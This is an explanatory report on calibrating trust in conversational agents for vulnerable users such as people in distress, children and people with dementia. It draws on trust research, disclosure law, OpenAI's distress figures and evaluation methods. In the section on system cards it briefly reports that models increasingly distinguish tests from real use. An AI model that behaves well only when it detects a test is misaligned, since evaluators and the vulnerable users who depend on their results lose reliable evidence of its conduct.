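# Trust in Conversational Agents That Serve Vulnerable Users

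## What trust, vulnerability and the human-agent pair mean

A conversational agent is software that people talk or type to in ordinary language. The term covers chatbots, voice assistants and dialogue agents, most of which now run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce language. People ask these agents about symptoms, medicines, debts and loneliness, and many of them are ill, distressed, very young or losing their memory. Researchers who study trust in conversational agents ask how much such people should rely on the answers, how much they do, and how to bring the two closer together.

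Suppose two people ask the same agent, in the same words, whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Both take an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic for high blood pressure, and neither mentions it. The agent tells both that they can take it for a few days, at the dose on the packet, with food. That advice would suit most healthy adults, but ibuprofen combined with those drugs can damage the kidneys. One of the two is a retired nurse, who notices that the agent never asked about other medicines, reads the leaflet and rings a pharmacist. The other is a man with early dementia who lives alone. He finds the reply clear and friendly, and takes the tablets for three weeks. A test of the agent alone would find no difference between the two cases, even though the error may seriously damage the man's kidneys and only led the nurse to make a phone call.

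### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from workplace research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can supervise them. Trust therefore requires something to be at stake, so a user does not need it to ask a chatbot for a limerick. The paper also separates trust from predictability. In its example, employees can predict that a manager will always punish whoever brings bad news, but they will not risk telling him anything. An agent that agrees with whatever the user types is similarly predictable, but that does not necessarily make it trusted.

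Nine years later Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They called the attitude trust and the behaviour reliance. Mayer and colleagues defined trust as the willingness to act, which is slightly closer to behaviour, but also distinguished it from the act. Combining the two gives a workable definition for conversational agents, in which trust is a user's willingness to depend on the agent when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain, and reliance is what the user then does, such as following the agent's advice.

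Trust in an agent and reliance on it often occur separately. A woman with stomach pain at night, far from any clinic, may follow a chatbot's advice despite doubting it, because she has no other help. Mayer and colleagues listed the lack of alternatives among the reasons people cooperate without trust. A teenager may believe what an agent tells him about a helpline and still not call. Lee and See noted a similar gap among machine operators, who sometimes trust the automation but leave it off because they have no time to engage it. An evaluator who only counts how often users follow advice will misjudge trust in all of these cases.

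Trustworthiness is how far the agent deserves trust, for a given task and a given user. Mayer and colleagues traced it to ability (skill in a specific domain), benevolence (a wish to do good to the trusting person apart from any profit) and integrity (adherence to principles that person accepts). Lee and See proposed counterparts for machines: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). Their version is easier to apply to a chatbot because a program has no goodwill to assess, though a user can reasonably ask whether the company behind it earns more when conversations run long. In Mayer's workplace model, ability, benevolence and integrity are the trusting person's perceptions. A warm tone can make an agent seem more benevolent without improving its advice, so testing is needed to establish how much trust the agent deserves.

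Users also mistrust agents for different reasons. In *A Need for Trust in Conversational Interface Research*, Edwards and Sanoubari (2019) pointed out that some users doubt an agent's competence, while others worry about what data it collects and who receives them. Better answers would reassure only the first group. In *CUI@CHI 2024*, a research workshop proposal, Desai, Dubiel and colleagues (2024) still found no generally accepted definition of trust for conversational interfaces, so trust scores from different studies may not measure the same thing.

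Before users know anything about a particular agent, their trust in it depends on a general disposition, which Mayer and colleagues called the propensity to trust. The evidence that Lee and See reviewed gives little support to the idea that trusting people are more at risk. People high in trust were no more gullible than others, and in one laboratory study of automation, those who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4% of the machine's failures, against 18.7% for those who scored low. Laboratory volunteers differ greatly from a child using a chatbot, but a personality questionnaire still looks like a poor way to find the users who need protection.

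### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the agent serves this user on this task. Lee and See drew calibration as a diagonal line on a graph of a person's trust against the automation's capability. Points above the line represent over-trust, and points below it represent under-trust, which they call distrust. Suppose a woman asks an agent to explain her blood tests, and its explanations are right for her nine times in ten. She over-trusts it if she treats every explanation as settled, and under-trusts it if she dismisses them all.

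Lee and See used three properties to describe well-matched trust, including calibration and resolution. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. Someone who has tried an excellent, a middling and a poor chatbot and trusts all three about equally has poor resolution. If his trust matches their average performance, he would appear well calibrated in a survey that reported only averages, even though he trusts the poor one too much and the excellent one too little.

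Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or a particular time. A man who lets an agent put a hospital letter into plain words but asks a pharmacist about doses shows functional specificity. Users need more of it with language models than with most machines. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities of leading systems as "jagged", meaning that a system can excel at some hard tasks and fail at others that look simpler. A human expert who solves a hard problem can usually solve an easy one, but users who assume the same of a chatbot will sometimes be wrong. Temporal specificity matters when an agent changes. If a developer replaces the model behind an app overnight, a user whose trust formed over the past six months is still relying on experience with the old model.

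Keeping track of which tasks an agent does well, and updating that judgment as the agent changes, takes memory and attention. This is hard for anyone in acute distress, and many people with dementia can't do it. The agent's designers or suppliers will have to do much of this work for these users, for instance by limiting the agent to tasks it does well.

### Misuse and disuse

Badly matched trust causes harm through how it leads people to behave. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is over-reliance, from disuse, which is neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is some paper mills where operators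 rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. The man with the sore knee misused his agent. A depressed student who closes a useful self-help chatbot after one clumsy reply is an example of disuse, which can be just as harmful if she has nobody else to talk to.

According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the danger is. The same arithmetic applies to chatbots that screen for signs of crisis. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 users who mention low mood are in immediate danger, and the agent detects 9 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. It will then interrupt about 59 people with a crisis message, about 50 of whom did not need one. Some of those 50 will learn to ignore the message, and some will stop using the agent. Whether the false alarms are justified depends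 on what the message does for the 9 and what the other 50 lose.

Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on people. An example would be a clinic that replaces its telephone line with a chatbot without considering patients who cannot type. Patients who use the chatbot because they have no other way to reach the clinic are not over-trusting it, and the term is useful because it attributes some failures of reliance to the institution.

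### ELIZA

People confided in conversational programs almost as soon as such programs existed. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA and gave it a script called DOCTOR, which imitates a psychotherapist who turns the patient's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA* that the program scans a sentence for a keyword, splits the sentence with a template for that keyword, and builds a reply from the pieces. Given "It seems that you hate me", it finds "you" and "me", keeps the text between them, and produces "What makes you think I hate you" without using the meaning of "hate". If it finds no keyword, the program prints a remark without content or reuses something from earlier in the conversation.

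Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, described how his secretary asked to try ELIZA. She had long watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. By Mayer and colleagues' definition, this looks like the start of trust, since she was about to type something she did not want a person to see. Weizenbaum thought that users supply most of the understanding themselves. If a psychiatrist hears about a boat ride and answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes he has some purpose in asking, and people assumed the same of ELIZA. The program encouraged this because he had designed it to keep the conversation going, even if that meant concealing its misunderstandings. He concluded that it should reveal them instead.

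The story is a single anecdote from the program's author. In *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Eliza Archaeology, 2024), David Berry reports that his research group has not been able to identify the secretary, and that the famous sample conversation exists in several versions and shows signs of having been tidied before publication. *Inventing ELIZA* (Berry, Ciston and colleagues, 2025) also argues that the program was a more sophisticated platform than its reputation suggests. None of this changes the observation that matters for trust, which is that a person can know what a program is and confide in it anyway. In his 1976 book, which Eliza Archaeology quotes, Weizenbaum wrote that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

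### Who is vulnerable, and when

Everyone who trusts is vulnerable in the sense that Mayer and colleagues intended, because everyone who trusts can lose something. In the narrower sense, a vulnerable user is one who is more likely than most to be harmed by a bad answer, or less able to notice it or recover from it. This vulnerability can be permanent or temporary.

The bioethicist Florencia Luna argued in 2009 that vulnerability comes in layers and should not be used as a label for whole groups. On her account, being a woman does not make a person vulnerable, but living in a country that denies reproductive rights adds a layer, poverty adds another, and education or money may reduce the effect. In a 2014 collection on the ethics of vulnerability, Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds distinguished inherent vulnerability, which comes from having a body that can fall ill and needs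 other people, from situational vulnerability, which comes from circumstances such as losing a job. They called situational vulnerability pathogenic when it arises from abusive or unjust relations, or from well-meant help that makes matters worse. For example, a service might introduce a chatbot to reach isolated people and leave them with less human contact than before. On either account, the nurse in the opening case could become vulnerable next month, after a bereavement or during a high fever.

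With that caution, several groups recur because particular layers are common in them:

- People in mental distress may have trouble weighing advice at the moment they ask for it, and the stakes can be extreme; OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
- Children have less knowledge to check an answer against, and often no adult nearby to ask.
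- Older people with cognitive impairment may forget what they told the agent or what it advised. Age alone is weaker grounds for concern: Desai and colleagues suggest only that older people may be more exposed if they know little about AI.
- People with intellectual disabilities may struggle to put a problem into words, or to follow a long reply.
- People with little schooling, or who use the agent in a second language, can lack the vocabulary for a symptom and then receive an answer that they can only half read.

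Direct evidence from vulnerable users is scarce. *The ethics of using virtual assistants to help people in vulnerable positions* (Kraaijeveld, van Heijster and colleagues, 2025) draws on Dutch focus groups with 23 people who receive care and 13 caregivers. The care recipients, whose diagnoses included intellectual disability, autism, acquired brain injury and mental disorder, were reacting to plans for a chatbot that would help them find support. One advantage they saw was that a chatbot could be an easier first step than telephoning a stranger, which can be too much for someone in a depressive episode. They also expected it to handle only simple, standard questions. The groups met between September 2022 and February 2023, when ChatGPT was just appearing, and today's agents can handle more than that. The participants' accounts of their own difficulties in asking for help are much less dated.

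Many people in these groups dislike the word "vulnerable", with reason. It can make a capable adult sound like a patient, and institutions have long used it to justify making decisions for other people. If an agent tries to protect a man with an intellectual disability by giving him shorter and vaguer answers than it gives his sister, it treats him worse because of a label. The usual reply, which comes from Luna, is that a layer describes a person in a situation, so it is a reason to change the situation and only weak evidence about the person's general competence. The Dutch project is a practical example of this reply, since people with cognitive impairments worked on it throughout as co-researchers and helped to moderate the focus groups and analyse what participants said.

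This reply only partly answers the objection. Any age limit a regulator sets will misclassify some people on each side of it. The Dutch chatbot also sorts people, because it uses AI to recognise different types of users and adapts its manner to them. Telling users about this and letting them switch it off would answer much of the remaining objection, at least for adults. Testing every agent for an average user instead would disadvantage the people furthest from the average.

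### Why the pair is the unit to judge

Lee and See's graph plots the automation's capability on one axis, as though it were the same for every user. That simplification is tolerable for an autopilot, but a conversational agent's capability depends partly on the user, starting with the information the user gives it. One participant in the study by Kraaijeveld and colleagues said that "formulating your request for help, is a request for help in itself". Another had aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, and did not expect to be able to write a question down clearly. Care professionals added that people often ask about tax when they need help with debt, and that this need emerges only as the conversation goes on.

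The quality of the answer then depends on how the user takes part in the conversation. ELIZA worked well as long as people played the part of a patient, but Weizenbaum remarked on how quickly its responses deteriorated when they stopped. Modern agents tolerate far more, but they too can only work with the words and facts they receive. Finally, somebody has to catch the mistakes. A caregiver in the Dutch study asked how one could know where an answer comes from "and that it is right". Unlike the nurse, the man with dementia had no way to find out.

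These effects multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent answers correctly 95% of the time when it has all the relevant facts and 50% of the time when it lacks some.

| | Nurse | Man with dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the agent all the relevant facts | 95% | 60% |
| Receives a correct answer | 93% | 77% |
| Catches an answer that is wrong | 80% | 10% |
| Is left with a wrong answer uncaught | 1.5% | 21% |

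The last row is the chance of a wrong answer times the chance of missing it, and it is fourteen times as high for the man as for the nurse, though both use the same software. Suppose the developer raised accuracy on fully described cases from 95% to 99%, the sort of gain a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) would measure. The nurse's risk would fall by half, to 0.7%, but the man's would fall only from 21% to about 19%, because most of his risk comes from what he leaves out and what he fails to notice. If the agent instead asked him about other medicines, so that it had the facts 90% of the time, his risk would drop below 9%.

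It makes sense to judge the human-agent pair, which is one user or kind of user together with the agent they use, by what the two achieve jointly. The same level of trust can therefore be right in one pair and reckless in another. Judging the pair need not shift the blame for failures onto users. A man who forgets to mention his tablets cannot easily change his memory, but the developer can make the agent ask about them. Nobody can test every pair, so evaluators have to choose kinds of user and hope that the people within each kind are alike in the ways that matter. A relative or carer who reads the agent's answers can also change the result completely, so the evaluation should include that person.

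Matching trust to a particular pair therefore follows an order. The early steps take little effort and put no one at risk, and they may rule out an agent before any vulnerable person tries it.

1. Find out what the developer discloses about the agent, how it was made and how it performed in tests.
2. Find out who has tested it independently, with freedom to publish.
3. Test the agent's answers for the people who will use it, with their circumstances in view.
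4. Test those people and the agent together.
5. Learn why users believe what the agent tells them.
6. Follow how their trust changes over weeks and months.
7. Measure the trust and compare it with how well the pair performs.
8. Correct trust that is too high or too low, and check that the correction worked.

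## Finding out what the developer discloses

Anyone choosing an agent for a vulnerable person can start by reading what its developer has published and asking for what is missing. Transparency here means disclosing that the user is talking to a machine, how the developer built and tested the agent, and what a particular answer is based on. Developers often disclose one of these without the others. For example, a companion app can label every message "AI" while its developer publishes nothing about how it responds to a user who mentions suicide.

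### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

A carer should ask the developer when the notice that the agent is an AI appears, whether it reappears, and what the agent replies if the user asks whether it is a person. A useful answer from the developer includes the exact wording in the user's language and some evidence that similar users understood it. The carer can check much of this by opening the app and asking the agent whether it is a person, preferably while it is playing a character the user likes.

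European Union law now requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI. The requirement is in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. *You Talkin’ to Me*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left Article 50 largely unchanged. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The only grace period, which ended on 2 December 2026, covered machine-readable marks on content from older systems and did not exempt chatbots from identifying themselves.

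The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI companions and robotic pets among the systems that need a notice. If an agent is open to the general public, its provider has to assume that children, older people and disabled people will use it, and adapt the notice to them. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own, and neither is calling the agent an "assistant" or mentioning that it uses LLMs. The stated purpose is to prevent over-reliance and let people calibrate their trust.

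Providers may leave out the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are talking to AI. The nurse fits that description better than the man with dementia. The European Commission wants the exception read narrowly. In *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, includes older people, disabled people and minors in the audience when it considers what is obvious.

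California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must give a clear notice where a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. At least every three hours, it must also remind users it knows to be minors that the chatbot is not human and suggest that they take a break, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill*. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* notes that the law does not specify how an operator should tell minors from adults. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, applies to users of any age. It requires a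 notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

These rules suit some users better than others. A reminder every three hours may interrupt a teenager who talks to a companion all evening, but a man with dementia who opens the app for ten minutes at a time will never see one. He needs a label that stays on the screen. The Commission's guidelines suggest such labels where the context and risk justify them, along with repeated spoken reminders in long voice conversations. They also warn that people stop paying attention to notices they see too often.

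Whether notices improve trust is less clear. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted to be alone with it. More recent experiments found an effect, though on other kinds of user. Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker (*Machines vs. Humans*, 2019). Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers did, but disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by about 80%. Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI (*AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, 2024).

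In both experiments, the notice lowered people's opinion of the conversation, even though its quality was the same. Because the same notice appears before both good and bad advice, it changed how much people trusted the agent without helping them judge when to trust it. Reactions may have softened since AI became part of ordinary life. The better argument for the notice is honesty, because a lonely person is entitled to know whether they are talking to a person.

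### How the developer built and tested the agent

A clinic, school or care home that is buying an agent can put questions to the vendor before signing anything:

- Which model answers, in which version, and can the app switch to another one during a conversation?
- What standing instructions have you given the model, and who tested the two together?
- Which dangers to users like ours did you test for, who wrote the test conversations, and who graded the replies?
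- How many conversations did you test, and how many went wrong?
- What has changed since the test, and will you warn us before the next change?

Suppose a vendor answers that nurses wrote 400 conversations in Dutch, each mentioning a medicine, and that the current version of the agent failed to ask about other medicines in 36 of them. The buyer now knows the failure rate for one danger, 9%, and can ask what the agent did in those 36 cases. Phrases such as "clinically informed" and "rigorously tested" provide no such information. The buyer needs the number of tests even when the agent passed them all, because after 100 conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

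A relative at home usually has no vendor to question and so depends on public information. The broadest survey of that information covers the companies that build the underlying models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, from training data to policies on misuse. Two members of the research team scored every indicator separately, and the companies could contest the results. The average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

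The average had been 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues read the fall as a decline in transparency. Part of the fall must come from changes to the questions, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only 9 were unchanged, and the team had deliberately made several stricter. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, and in 2025 it did not.

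Someone judging an agent for a vulnerable user will find a few parts of the score more useful than the overall score. The table lists six companies with widely used chatbots and the share of indicators each satisfied in the most relevant areas.

| | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Monitoring after release | Usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60% | 80% | 57% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 60% | 80% | 71% | 20% |
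| Google | 20% | 40% | 43% | 0% |
| Meta | 20% | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These scores measure disclosure, so a company could publish poor test results and still score well. They also describe the flagship models of May 2025, which the companies have since replaced. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Three reported how well their safeguards worked. None disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers cannot tell whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or had memorised it. No indicator specifically covers how well a model serves a child or a person in distress.

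Companies usually publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that its standard tests for new releases would include emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. Readers who find such results should check who graded the replies, how long the conversations ran, and which earlier model the company chose for comparison. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real conversations.

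The Index scores companies that build models, so it leaves out most makers of companion and wellness apps. California's SB 243 now requires companion app operators to keep a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for directing users to crisis services, and to publish it on their websites. This may be the most useful public document about a companion app, and a carer in any country can look for it. The page should explain what triggers the protocol, what the user then sees, and whether a person ever reads the conversation.

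From 1 July 2027 operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and the state will publish data from the reports. The count will be hard to interpret. If one app makes 40,000 referrals and another 4,000, the first may have more users in distress, a more sensitive detector or more users overall. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required regular independent audits with a public summary, and counts of conversations in which suicidal thoughts came up, including those where the chatbot raised the subject. Those counts would have been better evidence of how the agents behave.

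European law leaves a similar gap. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) draws on tests of Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI by students and staff at Sciences Po's law clinic. It concludes that existing rules are promising in theory but of limited practical use against designs that encourage dependence. An app can satisfy Article 50 with a well-worded notice without disclosing anything about such designs.

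### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

The most detailed disclosure about vulnerable users so far is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. The company estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two percentages into 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

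To produce such estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and measured how often matching conversations occur in real use. It called the results initial and warned that they might change materially. Such conversations are difficult to detect because they are so rare, and OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

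Those errors can have a large effect. Suppose that 0.10% of users are planning suicide, and that the detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everybody else. It will flag 0.15% of users. It would flag the same share if 0.25% of users were planning suicide and it found 60% of them with no false alarms. The same published figure could therefore correspond to 800,000 people or 2 million. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates or explain whether it had corrected for them, so outsiders cannot narrow the range.

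The company also reported that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had made its responses much safer. It used an automated grader to test the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the model's responses with those of the older GPT-4o.

| | Acceptable responses, earlier GPT-5 (automated) | Acceptable responses, updated GPT-5 (automated) | Reduction in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o (clinicians) |
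|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The last two columns are difficult to reconcile. On emotional reliance, the automated grader marked 3% of the updated model's responses as failures. If the clinicians had also marked only 3% as failures, a 42% reduction would mean that GPT-4o had failed in only about 5% of cases, even though OpenAI had picked the conversations for their difficulty. It seems more likely that the clinicians were stricter than the grader or saw harder conversations. The absolute failure rates from the clinicians' review would settle this, but OpenAI gave only the reductions.

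The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable. An automated score of 97% therefore means close agreement with OpenAI's own guides, on questions where experts often differ. The test conversations were also deliberately harder than ordinary ones, so their failure rates do not show how often ChatGPT fails users in daily life, as OpenAI pointed out.

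Irina Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that the New York Times published an opinion article by Steven Adler, who had led safety research projects at OpenAI, one day after the announcement. Adler argued that the public deserved proof rather than the company's word. His demand is fair, but OpenAI also took a risk by publishing anything, because a company that counts its distressed users can expect headlines about a million of them, while a competitor that never counts avoids that coverage.

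### Why developers publish so little

Companies share less about risks than about capabilities, which help to sell the product, and Wan and colleagues suggest liability as one reason. If a developer tests for a danger and publishes the result, people the danger later harms can use that result as evidence against the developer. Copyright lawsuits also discourage developers from disclosing their training data, and competition discourages them from disclosing their computing resources. Of the companies that declined to take part in the Index, one said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for a business that sells to companies, and a third said it was too busy.

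Withholding some information also protects users. Developers cannot publish the conversations of suicidal people, and a full account of what triggers a safeguard would help people evade it. If developers release their test conversations, later models may learn from them and the test will lose its value. These are good reasons to withhold the raw material, but not the number of tests, the failure rate or the grading instructions.

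IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the Index covers and stay in business. But IBM is an imperfect model for other developers because it sells mainly to companies, whose buyers can demand documentation before they sign. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four business-focused companies it scored were considerably more open than those that sell to consumers. A teenager who downloads a companion app has no such bargaining power, but hospitals, schools and insurers do, and they could use it on behalf of the people they serve.

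Some disclosures provide little information because they go out of date. All 13 companies in the Index publish a log of changes to their models, but six, including Meta and xAI, have not published a procedure for numbering versions and retiring old ones. A user may also be talking to a different model from the one he selected. By late October 2025, OpenAI was redirecting sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considered safer. This probably protects users, but an evaluator who tests the selected model with everyday questions, such as ones about recipes, will learn little about the model that answers a person in crisis.

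Many apps run on a model from another company. The app's maker writes the standing instructions, chooses the character and decides what the agent remembers, while the model's developer knows how it was trained. Each can refer questions to the other. The European Commission places the duty to tell users they are talking to AI on whoever offers the agent under its own name, since Article 50 of the AI Act does not explicitly cover the underlying model. Separate rules in the Act require developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build on them. An app maker in Europe may therefore have unpublished information about the model, and a clinic can reasonably ask for the relevant parts.

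### What a particular answer rests on

Even when an agent has tested well, a user can still be left wondering about a particular answer. An evaluator should ask whether the agent looked something up or answered from its training, which source it used and how recent it is, and which of the user's own statements it took into account. A useful reply about the ibuprofen advice would cite a specific passage in a current medicines leaflet. It would also disclose that the agent had assumed the user took no other medicines, a mistake a pharmacist could spot at once.

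Showing users this information does not guarantee that they understand it. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) gave 16 people four search tasks, including identifying a mushroom, and four versions of a chatbot that searched the web. The first version showed only an answer. The second added sources, the third also showed the search query the system had written from the user's question, and the fourth added a yes-or-no line on whether the answer appeared in the sources.

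Participants liked the sources and often opened them, but most did not realise from them that the chatbot was searching the web. Only three realised this, and they already knew more than the others about how such systems work. Eleven were unclear how the data, the language model and their own question combined to produce a reply. One explained that the system predicts the next word, but then described it looking up answers in a database. Many used the displayed search query to continue the search themselves in an ordinary search engine, which the researchers had not planned.

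Average satisfaction, on a seven-point scale, went from 5.0 with the plain version to 4.6, 3.4 and 4.3 as the chatbot revealed more. This is weak evidence that transparency annoys people, because everyone used the versions in the same order and may have grown tired or more critical. A satisfaction survey can also record sensible reactions as disappointment. One participant opened a link, found that it had nothing to do with mushrooms, and decided to check the other sources. Another, whose chatbot had avoided a risky answer, said it did "a spectacular job in like not killing me" but had not completed the task.

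The participants were mostly young, nearly all who reported their education had a master's degree, and all regularly used chatbots for search. If they could not work out what an answer was based on, a person with little schooling or failing memory is unlikely to do better with the same links. But most people take medicines safely without knowing any pharmacology, because a pharmacist and a regulator have read the documents for them. Disclosure about an agent can work the same way if the people who choose it for others read the documents and refuse agents whose makers won't supply them.

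## Finding out who has tested the agent independently

Even the most detailed system card is a company's account of its own product. Independent evaluation is testing by people whom the developer does not employ or control and who are free to publish their findings. A search for such tests of a particular agent will usually find few or none, so it helps to know what each kind of evidence is worth and why so much of it is missing.

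### Grading the evidence

Evidence about an agent comes in roughly six kinds, from the developer's advertising to records of what happened after release.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's claim | What the developer intends the agent to do | Whether the agent does it |
| Developer's own test | How often the agent failed in conversations the developer chose | Whether the developer chose easy ones or left out bad results |
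| Outside benchmark | How several agents compare on the same questions | How real users would ask, and what they would do with the answers |
| Outside study with users | Whether people like these can use the agent, and what goes wrong | Whether the agent caused any change in them |
| Randomised trial | Whether the agent helped more, on average, than whatever the comparison group received | Rare harms, later versions, and people the trial excluded |
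| Monitoring after release | Harms that are rare or slow, or that appear only in groups nobody tested | Whether the agent caused them, unless there is a comparison group |

A study that follows users without a comparison group can easily mislead, because people tend to download a self-help chatbot when they feel at their worst, and many would feel better a month later without it. A randomised trial deals with this by randomly assigning people to the agent or to something else. The two groups should then recover at the same rate unless the agent makes a difference.

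A trial's result depends heavily on what the comparison group receives. If that group is on a waiting list, the trial cannot separate the effect of the agent's advice from the effect of having something to talk to. *Conversational Agents in the Treatment of Mental Health Problems* (Gaffney, Mansell and Tai, 2019) reviewed 13 studies, and in five of them the agent reduced distress more than no treatment or plain information did. Two others gave students either a problem-solving program called MYLO or Weizenbaum's ELIZA. Distress fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them, although MYLO's users rated their problems as better resolved. If MYLO had been compared with a waiting list instead, it might well have looked like an effective treatment for distress.

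Trials are also too small to find rare harms. If an agent seriously harms one user in 1,000, a trial with 200 users has an 82% chance of recording no serious harm. The trial would need about 3,000 users to have a 95% chance of recording at least one case.

Monitoring after release can find such cases because a popular agent has millions of users, but somebody has to notice the harm and connect it to the agent. The man with dementia who took ibuprofen for three weeks is unlikely to tell his doctor that a chatbot recommended it. Press reports and lawsuits reveal some of the cases that monitoring misses. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) point out in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that these cases are not representative of a wider population and do not establish a cause, though enough have accumulated to draw the attention of clinicians and regulators.

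A randomised trial is a stronger method than a benchmark, but it can be weaker evidence for a particular decision if it tested an older model on different users. Suppose a clinic is choosing an agent for patients with depression. One agent did well in a randomised trial three years ago, with university students and an earlier model. The other has had no trial, but last month an outside team tested its current version on 300 conversations written by psychiatrists and published the 12 failures. The trial shows that an agent of this design can help some people. The benchmark shows that the software the clinic's patients would use failed in 4% of the test conversations. Before choosing either agent, a cautious clinic would ask somebody to run the same 300 conversations on the first one, which takes days.

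A test can also be only partly independent. A university team may have taken the developer's money, tested a version that the developer supplied, or agreed to show it the results before publication. Journals usually require authors to declare funding, but a reader may have to ask the team about the rest. A personal stake does not always distort the result. Gaffney, Mansell and Tai had each worked on at least one of the MYLO trials, and they still reported that it did no better than ELIZA at reducing distress.

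### What systematic reviews found

Only one of the 13 studies in the 2019 review explicitly evaluated and reported safety. Most of the agents let users type or speak freely, so a user could have mentioned suicide, and Gaffney and colleagues cited earlier evidence that agents of this kind often responded badly. The studies also involved few of the people clinicians would worry about most. Seven recruited through universities. The only one that recruited through clinicians aimed for 52 participants and ended with 28. Three studies followed people up after the intervention ended.

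Most of those agents followed scripts, but language models were taking over by the end of 2024. In a 2025 review in *World Psychiatry*, Hua, Siddals and Ma examined 160 studies from 2020 to 2024 and sorted them into three tiers: bench tests of the software, pilot studies of whether people will use it, and tests of whether symptoms improve. Agents built on language models accounted for 45% of new studies in 2024. Of the studies of these agents, 77% were still at an early stage of validation and only 16% tested whether symptoms improved, compared with 47% of studies across all kinds of chatbot. Researchers had therefore tested the effect on symptoms far more often for the older programs than for the ones replacing them.

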